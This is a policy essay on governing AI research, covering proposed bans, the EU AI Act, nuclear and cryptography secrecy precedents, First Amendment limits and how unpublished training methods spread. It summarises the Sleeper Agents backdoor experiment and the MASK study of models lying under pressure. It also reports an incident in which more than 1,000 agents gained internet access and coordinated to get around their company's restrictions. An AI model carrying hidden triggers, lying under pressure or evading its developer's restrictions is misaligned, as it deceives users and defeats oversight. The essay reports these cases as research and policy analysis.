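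A ban on deceptive systems could also stop experiments meant to make AI safer. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They tested whether standard safety training would remove the hidden behaviour and found that it often did not. The ban would need an exemption for experiments like this, which officials would also have to define.

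The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says it is still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies support it.

### Exempting research before release

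Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any other AI system or model before the developer sells it or puts it into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. Officials can apply this pre-release cutoff without making predictions, because they can usually establish when a product came out.

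The exemption is less complete for large general-purpose models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and it may learn this before training ends. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training run. A company that intends to sell a model in the EU therefore has some duties during development, though none of them forbids a training method.

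Release is a poor place to draw the line if the danger arises inside the laboratory. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, refers to an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents gained access to the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. This happened during a test, before anyone had offered the system to customers. The Act also largely exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might use its strongest model this way to speed up its own research.

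### Applying the rules to the cases

The table applies the rules to the four cases. It uses the example list of AI experiments above and assumes that the list covers experiments on models of every size.

| Rule | FlashAttention | RLHF | Interpretability | Nesterov's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects, Scher and colleagues | Unclear | Early work allowed, use on language models probably restricted | Allowed until it leads to a better training method | Allowed |
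| Subjects, website version | Restricted | Early work unclear, use on language models restricted | Allowed until it improves frontier models | Probably allowed until developers adopt it |
| Experiments | Reviewed | Probably missed | Missed | Missed |
| Result | Allowed | Allowed on small models, paused at 10²⁵ FLOP | Probably allowed on existing models | Allowed |
| Stage | Exempt | Exempt until release | Exempt | Exempt |

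Whether a rule covers FlashAttention depends on the unit used to measure efficiency. Scher and colleagues would restrict methods that dramatically reduce the "computational resources" needed. If that means FLOP, FlashAttention is legal, but if it means chip-hours, a threefold saving probably counts as dramatic. Such a saving would help someone with a hidden cluster as much as a threefold saving in FLOP. The website version avoids the problem by covering every gain in efficiency, including gains that only make permitted models cheaper to run. A drafter who wants to protect a limit on chips should therefore define efficiency in chip-hours on a named chip.

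The experiment list does not catch RLHF because it covers methods proposed to save compute, and nobody proposed RLHF for that reason. Yet RLHF led people to prefer a small model's answers to those of a model more than a hundred times its size. Preference is not the same as general capability, and the small model did not know more than the large one. An official would have to decide whether making existing abilities easier to use counts as making a model more capable. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill might also prevent developers from using RLHF to make a large model safer.

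Interpretability research becomes hard to regulate when someone uses a finding for another purpose. Restricting the description of induction heads would have been unreasonable and would have deprived safety researchers of a useful result. But the alternative to attention that followed was an attempt to build more efficient language models. A subject list could restrict that later work without restricting the original finding, but anyone could still use the finding to repeat the work in secret.

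Nearly every test for coverage would exempt a theorem about optimisation, and probably should. Very few such theorems ever affect AI training, and those that do may take decades. A rule broad enough in 1983 to cover Nesterov's result on accelerated gradient methods would also have covered much of applied mathematics.

### The dispute over a narrow list

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary here because a compute limit becomes less effective as methods improve. They expect the restrictions to be somewhat broad within AI but to do little damage outside it.

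They are confident partly because few people do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think that the group critical to frontier development numbers in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute needed to develop a frontier model. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. If the rule only has to reach a few thousand specialists, officials can explain it to them directly and answer their questions.

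Scher and colleagues also expect most researchers to obey the law. Governments could begin by regulating funding and publication, and even an imprecise rule would discourage people who want a normal career. The biology rules work partly this way, because institutions review projects themselves and researchers do not want to lose their grants. A list of covered research can start with the most worrying work and change as the field does. On this view, a few wrong decisions in borderline cases are acceptable if the rules stop most dangerous research.

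Critics answer that the small group builds the largest models but did not invent all the methods in them. Muon came out of a public contest and FlashAttention out of university research. This partly weakens the argument from the group's small size. A large developer still has to adopt an outside method before it appears in a frontier model, so a rule aimed at a few thousand people could slow its use there. The rule would not prevent someone with a hidden cluster from using the published version.

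A deeper objection is that nobody can predict the effects of research from a proposal. A reviewer in 2017 who read about simulated robots doing backflips had no good reason to expect ChatGPT. By 2022, when OpenAI was applying the same method to GPT-3, a reviewer could have expected a more useful language model. Prediction becomes easier as researchers move from an idea towards a general-purpose product. This favours leaving early work alone and restricting the adaptation of methods to general-purpose models. Such a rule allows some dangerous ideas to circulate, but officials have some chance of making the necessary judgements correctly.

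Researchers will still discover restricted results by accident, and the draft's Article IX would require each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing them. This is better than punishing an honest researcher for an unexpected result, as a strict "seeks or achieves" rule might. The system depends on people recognising what they have found and trusting the government enough to report it.

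### The overlap between safety and capability research

Exempting safety research would make a ban more acceptable. Officials would then need to tell safety research apart from capability research, and researchers would have a strong incentive to describe their work as safety work.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether common safety tests can make this distinction. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. They then used principal component analysis to give each model a single capability score, based on the combination of tests that explains most of the variation between models. Finally, they checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety test.

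Scores on many safety tests correlated strongly with general capability. For example, a larger model tends to do better on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, because it knows more, even if its developers did nothing to make it more honest. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, had a much weaker correlation with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse on safety because they knew more.

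The finding shows that a developer could train a larger model, report a better score on some safety tests and claim an exemption, so a regulator should not accept such a score as proof that the work qualifies. It does not show that safety research itself makes models more capable. The correlation arises across models that differ in size, data and training, so it cannot isolate the effect of one method.

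Some of the same researchers later built a test meant to avoid the problem, described in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). They first ask a model what it believes when it has no reason to lie, then pressure it to say something else. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's stated belief. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest, which shows that researchers can separate at least one safety property from general knowledge.

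A regulator could build an exemption on the same principle. For example, it could fit this equation to existing models:

safety score = a + b × capability score + remainder

Research would qualify for the exemption if it increased the part of the safety score that capability does not explain, while leaving the capability score about the same. Training a model to lie less under pressure might qualify, but RLHF might not, at least if the capability tests measured how well a model follows instructions. Developers could tune their models to the tests, however. The exemption would also be of little use for interpretability research, which often produces an explanation rather than a better model. Officials would still need experts to judge such work case by case.

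### Who may change the definition

Any definition of restricted research will need regular revision. Scher and colleagues want the option to add new approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. The Research Controls division could therefore change the categories, the boundary between controlled and prohibited research, and the definition of restricted research.

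Critics see the expert body's power to redefine a ban as the most dangerous part of the draft, because it could be used against a rival company, an unpopular field or a competing country. Researchers can ask the division to clarify or change a category, but Article VIII gives them no right of appeal. A project that was legal when it began could become prohibited, and the draft requires each country to have penalties strong enough to deter violations.

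MIRI's *Summary* describes some checks. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could veto most changes to the definitions. A fundamental change would need a formal amendment and the consent of the whole council, and the members would review the agreement every three years. The veto should stop either of the two countries from using the list against the other. It gives researchers elsewhere less protection. If the United States and China both wanted to keep a third country from catching up, they could let the division ban a line of research in which that country was strong.

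The list could also become too weak. Companies will press for exemptions, and either council member could block the addition of a new subject if its own laboratories were good at it. A deadlock would leave the old list in force while the field advanced. Fast revision therefore conflicts with protection from abuse. As a compromise, the division could quickly place a new subject under monitoring, but would need the council's explicit approval, published reasons and a notice period before prohibiting it. Officials would then learn about new work early, and nobody would be punished under a definition that did not exist when they started.

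### Regulating developers, models or uses instead

Governments can avoid defining research by regulating whole companies instead. Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. They argue that the risks come from everything a large developer does, including experiments and internal use, not only from one model above a threshold. A trigger of $1 billion a year, for instance, would have covered OpenAI in 2024, when it spent about $5 billion on research compute alone.

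A company-wide rule can require security, risk assessments and reports on research without officials having to decide which projects are dangerous. A developer would have to report its large experiments, whether it called them safety work or capability work. The reports would include unpublished methods, which officials can't restrict through a list of subjects unless they know about them. The charters in the Sanders and Casar bill work similarly, except that whether a developer needs one depends on a compute threshold.

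| Target of the rule | Research it reaches | Research it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Most work inside the company, including unpublished methods | Universities, small companies, public contests, hidden groups |
| Large models | Work on models above the threshold | Methods that researchers find on small models |
| Particular uses | Little or none directly | Nearly everything before use |

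Rules on uses can prohibit designing a weapon with AI or require checks on software that selects job applicants. These rules interfere least with science, but they also help least against superintelligence, because people who fear a loss of control expect the harm to come from the system itself, possibly before anyone has chosen a use for it.

A developer rule would have covered OpenAI's work on RLHF but not the university research behind FlashAttention. That gap is tolerable for a government that mainly wants to know what the leading companies are doing. Monitoring is also easier to agree on than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only direct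 a federal centre to track AI systems that do AI research.

The gap is more serious for a government that wants a halt lasting many years, because published efficiency gains would keep reducing the number of chips a hidden group needs. Such a government would have to combine rules for large developers with a list of restricted subjects. Distributed training is probably the most promising subject to start with, because officials can define it by where and on what hardware the training takes place, without estimating how intelligent the resulting model will be.

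The website version of Article VIII covers all distributed training, which would include federated learning, a technique that lets phones improve a shared model without sending their users' data to a company. The version by Scher and colleagues covers only methods that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities or that would evade the thresholds. This exempts federated learning, but regulators would again have to predict what a method could eventually do. A workable rule might instead restrict methods for training one general-purpose model above 10²² FLOP, the draft's monitoring threshold, across unmonitored sites.

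## Restricting what researchers publish

Rules for large developers don't cover most university research. Once a university group posts a new training method online, anyone with a hidden cluster can use it. To prevent this, a government has to stop the researchers before they publish. US officials have tried this several times since the 1940s, mainly for research on nuclear weapons and cryptography, and most of the laws they used are still in force.

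### Nuclear weapons data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called Restricted Data. Since 1954 it has covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed an item from the category. Because the definition depends on subject matter, information can be restricted without an official classifying it. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home from textbooks has created Restricted Data, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that the government also does not need to show that anyone leaked the information.

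The law applies to academics and journalists as well as government staff. A person breaks it by disclosing the data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

The government has used the rule to stop a publisher only once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked the article in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, with a temporary order on 9 March and an injunction later that month.

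Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article could save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid failed approaches. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked an elementary feature of the nuclear chain reaction, a mistake that nobody noticed for about a year. He also found that some of the article's concepts were not public, even though Morland had no access to classified documents.

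Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because it concerned past events, the government had given no convincing reason for secrecy, and no specific statute forbade publication. He was also persuaded by what he called the "disparity of risk", because a court could later lift a mistaken ban on the magazine but could not undo a nuclear war that resulted from publication.

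The magazine argued that the article's three key concepts were already public, but Warren kept the injunction in place in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* ruling (1979). The injunction lasted about six months, until a newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter containing much of the same information and the government dropped the case (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The injunction bound only the magazine and those working with it, so it could not stop someone else from reaching the same result. The Progressive ran the article in November 1979, according to EBSCO. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

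Prosecuting people after they publish raises a different problem. Mark and Scher note that a trial can confirm secrets or reveal more, so agencies often deal with leaks through internal discipline. Similarly, if prosecutors charged someone with publishing an AI training method, rivals could learn that officials believed it worked.

### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows certain applications to the defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years, while one who obeys can claim compensation.

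These orders do reach privately funded work. According to If Anyone Builds It, the government has placed hundreds of them on cryptography patents over the decades. In 1978, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had one placed on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months.

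An order can come after researchers have already shared their work, as happened in 1987. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, had applied for a US patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password or any other secret. The order required them to warn everyone who knew about the method, but they had already lectured on it in several countries. The government soon withdrew this order too.

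The Act's main weakness for AI research is that it depends on a patent application. It does not cover someone who posts a method online without seeking a patent, or a company that keeps its method as a trade secret, and theorems cannot be patented at all. The orders would mostly affect universities and companies that want patents, which are probably among the easiest for a government to find anyway.

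### The disputes over cryptography

In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that its members might break arms export rules by presenting papers on cryptography. The inventors of RSA encryption paused mailing their paper while their university's lawyers considered the risk, then published it in 1978. That year Justice Department lawyers advised that using the arms rules to stop such publications would violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

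The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics, with Davida dissenting, recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their cryptography papers before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. Authors with something to lose were more likely to agree. In 1989 Xerox, a large government contractor, decided not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. A reviewer passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

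In the 1990s the dispute moved from papers to software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code, the version of a program that people write and read, for an encryption program he had written called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and the department then said it had not meant to restrict his accompanying paper. Bernstein won in the district court and again in 1999 before a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states. The panel held that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, so officials could not require a licence for it without proper safeguards against censorship. The appeals court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

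Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course. The Commerce Department told him he needed a licence to export the code in electronic form, but not to export a printed book containing it. In 2000 another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, covers source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

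By then, new rules let people post publicly available encryption code without a licence if they notified the government. Officials had spent more than twenty years trying to slow the spread of cryptography and had kept very little of it from determined foreign users. Bernstein and Junger are still useful precedents for an AI researcher, but the Supreme Court ruled on neither case.

### Why export rules exclude published research

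US export rules require a licence to send certain technology abroad or to share it with a foreign national inside the country. They exclude published information, such as papers in journals or on public websites, and fundamental research, whose results researchers intend to publish. One reason is that licensing cannot stop foreigners from reading what is already public. The rules also reflect the constitutional doubts that the Justice Department raised in 1978.

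The policy behind the research exclusion dates from 1985. Earlier in the decade, the Reagan administration had pressed scientists to withhold unclassified work, and in 1982 researchers withdrew about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department objected. Universities protested, and President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) then established that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Officials who wanted to control federally funded research for national security reasons would have to classify it. A legal briefing on Mondaq describes the directive as still current.

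Researchers lose the exclusion if they accept limits on publication for security or commercial reasons. Under a voluntary review system for AI papers, a university that let an agency veto its papers might need export licences before its foreign students could join the work. This is less likely if the agency can only give advice.

In 2025 and 2026, Congress and federal agencies put more pressure on the policy, mostly out of concern about China. According to Mondaq, the National Science Foundation restricted grants to people and institutions in certain foreign recruitment programmes, and the Defense Department announced tighter security for fundamental research. A bill introduced in September 2025 would deny federal money for fundamental research done with a broad range of Chinese universities. Congress dropped a proposal to make universities track some researchers after they left, so that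 later work for certain foreign organisations could be reported to the Commerce Department.

These measures restrict who gets public money, whom researchers collaborate with and what they must disclose, but none forbids researchers to publish a result. A later president could go further by revoking NSDD-189, which is only a directive, and the Commerce Department could narrow the exclusions in its own regulations. Either change would probably be challenged in court, but the executive branch could make it without Congress.

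The Commerce Department can also act quickly against technology that isn't public. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, as Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers. A similar letter would achieve nothing against a paper that is already online.

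### A university paper on a cheaper training method

Suppose a university group finds an optimizer that halves the compute needed to train a language model and wants to post a paper about it. An ordinary federal grant funded the work, and one author is a foreign student. The table shows which existing tools could stop the group from posting the paper.

| Tool | What triggers it | Would it stop this paper today? |
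|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons or special nuclear material | No |
| Patent secrecy order | A patent application and an agency's objection | Only if the university applies for a patent |
| Ordinary classification | Information that the government owns, produces or controls | No, unless the group works under a contract that gives the government control |
| Export rules | Release of controlled technology to foreigners | No, as long as the group intends to publish and has accepted no limits |
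| Terms of funding | A grant or contract that restricts publication | No, because an ordinary grant leaves the group free to publish |
| Voluntary request | An agency asks the authors to wait | Only if the authors agree |

Officials are most likely to see the paper early at the patent office. Universities often file a patent application shortly before a paper appears, to protect its commercial value. A secrecy order could stop the group from publishing if the group waited after filing, but it would come too late if the group posted the paper the same day.

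Ordinary classification would not help the government much. The 2009 executive order that governs it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. Officials could argue that a better optimizer has such a connection, but a private university's work would still be outside the government's control. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency currently has the authority to classify sensitive AI research. They think Congress would have to grant it explicitly, because the Supreme Court expects clear authorization when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance.

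The simplest new law would copy the Atomic Energy Act and make certain AI methods secret from the moment they are created. The ban would cover a paper before officials found it, which helps because researchers can post a method in minutes. However, researchers would have to recognise that they had found something secret. A bomb designer usually knows what the work is for, but a student who trains a small model slightly faster may see it as homework.

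Congress could instead require researchers to submit papers on certain subjects and give an agency a few weeks to object. The agency would have to keep its list of subjects current. Mark and Scher say an ordinary federal rule can take up to 90 days of White House review, 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review, not counting the time to write it. If methods improve 3× a year, developers would need about half as much compute for the same result after those 240 days. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt the agency from parts of this process. That would speed up rulemaking but also remove some of the checks on officials who can forbid people to publish.

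Even a successful ban on this one paper would not gain much time. If nobody else found the optimizer, a hidden group would need twice as much compute without it. Other improvements would make up for that in about seven and a half months at a rate of 3× a year, or in three months at 16×. Withholding a discovery as important as the Transformer would gain more time, but reviewers are unlikely to recognise one when it first appears. A government would have to hold back a large share of all papers on efficient training to gain several years.

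### Papers, code and weights under the First Amendment

A government order that forbids someone to publish is called a prior restraint, and US courts presume it is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, two justices wrote that the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher expect courts to treat enforcing an AI research classification scheme as a prior restraint and to apply this test. They think the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.

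The government's best precedent is the Progressive case. It could argue, as Judge Warren did in 1979, that the public can debate a dangerous technology without knowing the technical details, and that courts should accept some wrongful censorship when the alternative might be a catastrophe. Mark and Scher reply that Warren knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas in 2025 nobody had yet demonstrated that AI could cause comparable destruction. The cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026 give officials more evidence of what finished systems can do, but not of what would follow from publishing a training method.

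The requirement that the harm be "immediate" is an even bigger obstacle. Before a paper on efficient training could lead to a disaster, someone would have to get the chips, train a model, and then misuse it or lose control of it. The danger also comes from many small gains combined, but a court would examine each paper alone and see only a small gain. A judge who applied the usual test would probably allow all of them to be published.

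Officials might try to avoid the test by restricting whom researchers may help. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching law and peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack. Congress might similarly be able to stop researchers from training the staff of a named hostile organisation. But the decision concerned speech coordinated with such a group, so it gives little support for a ban on posting a paper publicly.

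Code is easier to restrict than a paper because a computer can execute it. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did and not at the ideas it expressed. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions that are unrelated to the ideas expressed. Under this test, the government has to show that the restriction serves an important interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The government passes this test much more often than the one for a prior restraint.

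A ban on code for a faster optimizer would fall somewhere between the cases. The code is functional, but unlike a program that unlocks a DVD, it does nothing harmful until someone uses it in a large training run. Researchers also publish such code so that others can check their results. A ban on the code would not stop a good programmer from writing a new version based on the paper, since a new optimizer may take only a few dozen lines.

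The legal case for restricting model weights is stronger. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher agree, because nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law can restrict weights because of the dangerous capabilities they provide, a reason courts have accepted even for source code.

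Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are a form of pure speech because of the material developers use and how they build the models. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, so the government would have to show a compelling reason for any restriction and restrict no more speech than necessary. This argument seems weaker for a model's weights than for the text the model writes, because the weights convey almost nothing to a person until a computer runs them.

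Whether model weights are speech is still an open question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore recommends that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections either way. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts have required of licensing systems for speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. These safeguards would be a minor constraint on a regulator compared with having a court strike down the whole system.

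Mark and Scher's analysis should be read with some caution. It misdescribes Snuffle as a tool for finding security flaws, and MIRI, where Scher works, presents the project (also listed as Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, 2025) as a starting point outside its team's expertise. Still, it is plausible that, as they argue, a government can restrict weights most easily, code less easily and papers hardly at all. That would make algorithmic progress hard to control, because new methods spread mainly through papers and code.

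### Andreessen's account of a White House meeting

In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen told Bari Weiss of The Free Press that Biden administration officials had discouraged him from funding AI start-ups. He said he had objected that the government could not restrict mathematics that people already knew, and that the officials had answered that it had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates the meetings to May 2024 and reports that they played a key role in his decision to endorse Donald Trump.

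His later account, quoted by Mind Matters, is similar, but he added that officials planned to limit AI to two or three large companies and end the release of open code. His business partner Ben Horowitz remembered the exchange differently in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). In his telling, Horowitz told an official that regulating models amounted to outlawing mathematics, and the official replied that the government could do this and had done it "in the '40s around nuclear physics", some of which was still classified.

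The two men's accounts agree on the main point, but they run the same investment firm and both opposed the administration's AI policy. No public transcript shows what the officials said. Horowitz's version is more believable because Congress did make nuclear weapons data secret in 1946, and some of it remains secret. The larger claim, that whole branches of physics disappeared, does not fit the history well. Physicists had published the basic science of fission before the war, and the law covered weapons and nuclear materials, not physics in general. Horowitz wonders whether secrecy slowed fundamental physics, but he admits he does not know what the government classified.

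The administration's public decisions also conflict with the plan Andreessen described. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised against restricting open-weight models at that time. In January 2025 the department introduced export controls on the weights of advanced models but left out open-weight models, as the law firm King & Spalding explains. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). An official may still have made the remark, but these decisions suggest that it would have been a claim about what governments can do, not a description of settled policy.

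Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, scorns the investors who warned about Biden and then applauded when the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. This is a fair criticism of their consistency, but the controls restricted access to two products, which is quite different from making a field of mathematics secret.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

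Secrecy about nuclear research worked for a while, and it started before any law required it. As war approached, Leo Szilard persuaded other physicists to withhold results that might help Germany. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Mark and Scher cite the graphite paper as perhaps the most important one withheld. The result was new, few people could have produced it, and Germany had no other good source for it.

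Restricting publication could slow some AI research. A large developer may learn from expensive experiments that a method fails beyond a certain scale, and a rival who does not know this could waste months on it. But the mathematics needed to train a neural network is in textbooks and free online courses worldwide. A government that tried to keep new discoveries secret could not make this existing knowledge secret again, and many new methods are modest extensions of it.

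The difficulty of getting the materials also helped keep the hydrogen bomb from spreading. Warren doubted that anyone could build one without a large industry, so the small number of countries that had it in 1979, only five, doesn't show how much secrecy contributed. Chips play a similar role in AI, but each published method weakens the control on chips, so secrecy would be more useful in AI than it was for the bomb. It would also be harder to maintain, because other researchers can often find and test the same method on a single server.

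Congress changed the law in 1954 to let companies see some Restricted Data because it wanted a civilian nuclear industry. AI, by contrast, already has a very large industry, and companies lower their costs with the same methods that a government might want to hide. A law that made all these methods secret would need a permit system for thousands of employees from the start.

The largest difference is that researchers outside the United States publish much of the new work. An American secrecy law could not have kept DeepSeek from publishing its version of Muon, for example. China may become less open. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed adding AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports and immediately required companies to register such exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But the rules mainly cover sales,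 licences and changes of ownership, and it is not clear that posting a paper would count as an export.

An international agreement could in principle close this gap, which is why MIRI's draft would ban the publication and teaching of prohibited research in every member state. The United States would have particular trouble enforcing such a ban. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a treaty cannot give the government powers that the Constitution denies it. Even if the president signed a ban on publishing AI research and the Senate approved it, an American court could refuse to enforce it against a researcher who published.

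## Keeping unpublished methods from spreading

AI companies already keep many of their training methods secret, because a rival who copies a method saves the cost of developing it. A government can therefore try to slow the spread of these methods without censoring anyone, by helping companies guard them or by requiring a licence before companies share them abroad. Neither measure covers every way a method can leave a laboratory.

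### How a method leaves a laboratory

Unpublished methods most commonly spread when staff change jobs. An engineer who joins a rival isn't allowed to take code or documents, but will remember which ideas worked. California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar staff from working for a competitor. Trade secret law still applies there, but the former employer has to show that the rival used a particular secret, which is difficult when the rival's methods are secret too. British law lets employers restrict departing staff more. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain on full pay for up to a year before they could join a competitor.

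Methods are also easier to steal than models. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Unpublished methods are harder to contain than model weights, largely because they are so much smaller. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 2 terabytes. If the company lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold the model, a thief needs 200 days to copy it, and security staff have that long to notice. A description of a new training method may fit on one page, which someone can photograph or remember. Weights can also stay on a few guarded machines, whereas the engineers who use a method have to discuss it.

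Foreign companies can acquire methods legally by licensing a laboratory's code or buying the whole business. Rivals can also learn from a released model without its developer's help. They can guess its size from its price and speed, and see how much it reasons from the length of its answers. An open-weight model reveals more because anyone can inspect its structure, although the training data and training code usually remain private (ChinaTalk, 2026). Rivals also learn from a release that the approach works, so they can invest in it with less risk.

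Finally, another laboratory may find the same method for itself, as the inventors of RSA did while GCHQ was keeping its version secret. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that n people know a method, and each has a chance p of passing it on within a year. Suppose also that m rival laboratories each have a chance q of finding it in that time. If these events are independent:

chance that the method stays secret for a year = (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − q)ᵐ

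If each person who knows a method has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, a method known to 300 people has a 5% chance of staying secret for the year, assuming no rivals are looking for it. Sharing it with only 20 people raises the chance to 82%. But if five rivals each have a 20% chance of finding the method that year, the chance with 20 people falls to 27%, and it would be only 33% even if nobody leaked the method. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

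A method is less likely to be rediscovered if finding it takes more compute. Anyone with a server might find a better optimizer, but few laboratories can repeat an experiment that takes thousands of chips. Secrecy therefore delays rediscovery longest for compute-dependent methods and for knowledge of which ideas fail at large scale.

| Route | What could slow it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
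| Staff who change employer | Telling fewer people, paid leave before a new job | What people remember after the leave ends |
| Theft | Better security for messages and documents as well as weights | Anything short enough to memorise |
| Licensing or sale of the company | Export licences, reviews of foreign investment | Informal contact between researchers |
| Inference from a released model | Hiding the model's reasoning, delaying release | The knowledge that the method works |
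| Independent discovery | Only restrictions on the rival's own research or compute | Most methods that are cheap to test |

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. The company said the model's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning, but it did not publish the training method. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive position.

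Ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek previewed a similar model. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's preview, DeepSeek released the weights of R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. R1 roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming.

The central calculation is short. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a score, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then works out how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of the group:

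advantage = (score − average score in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

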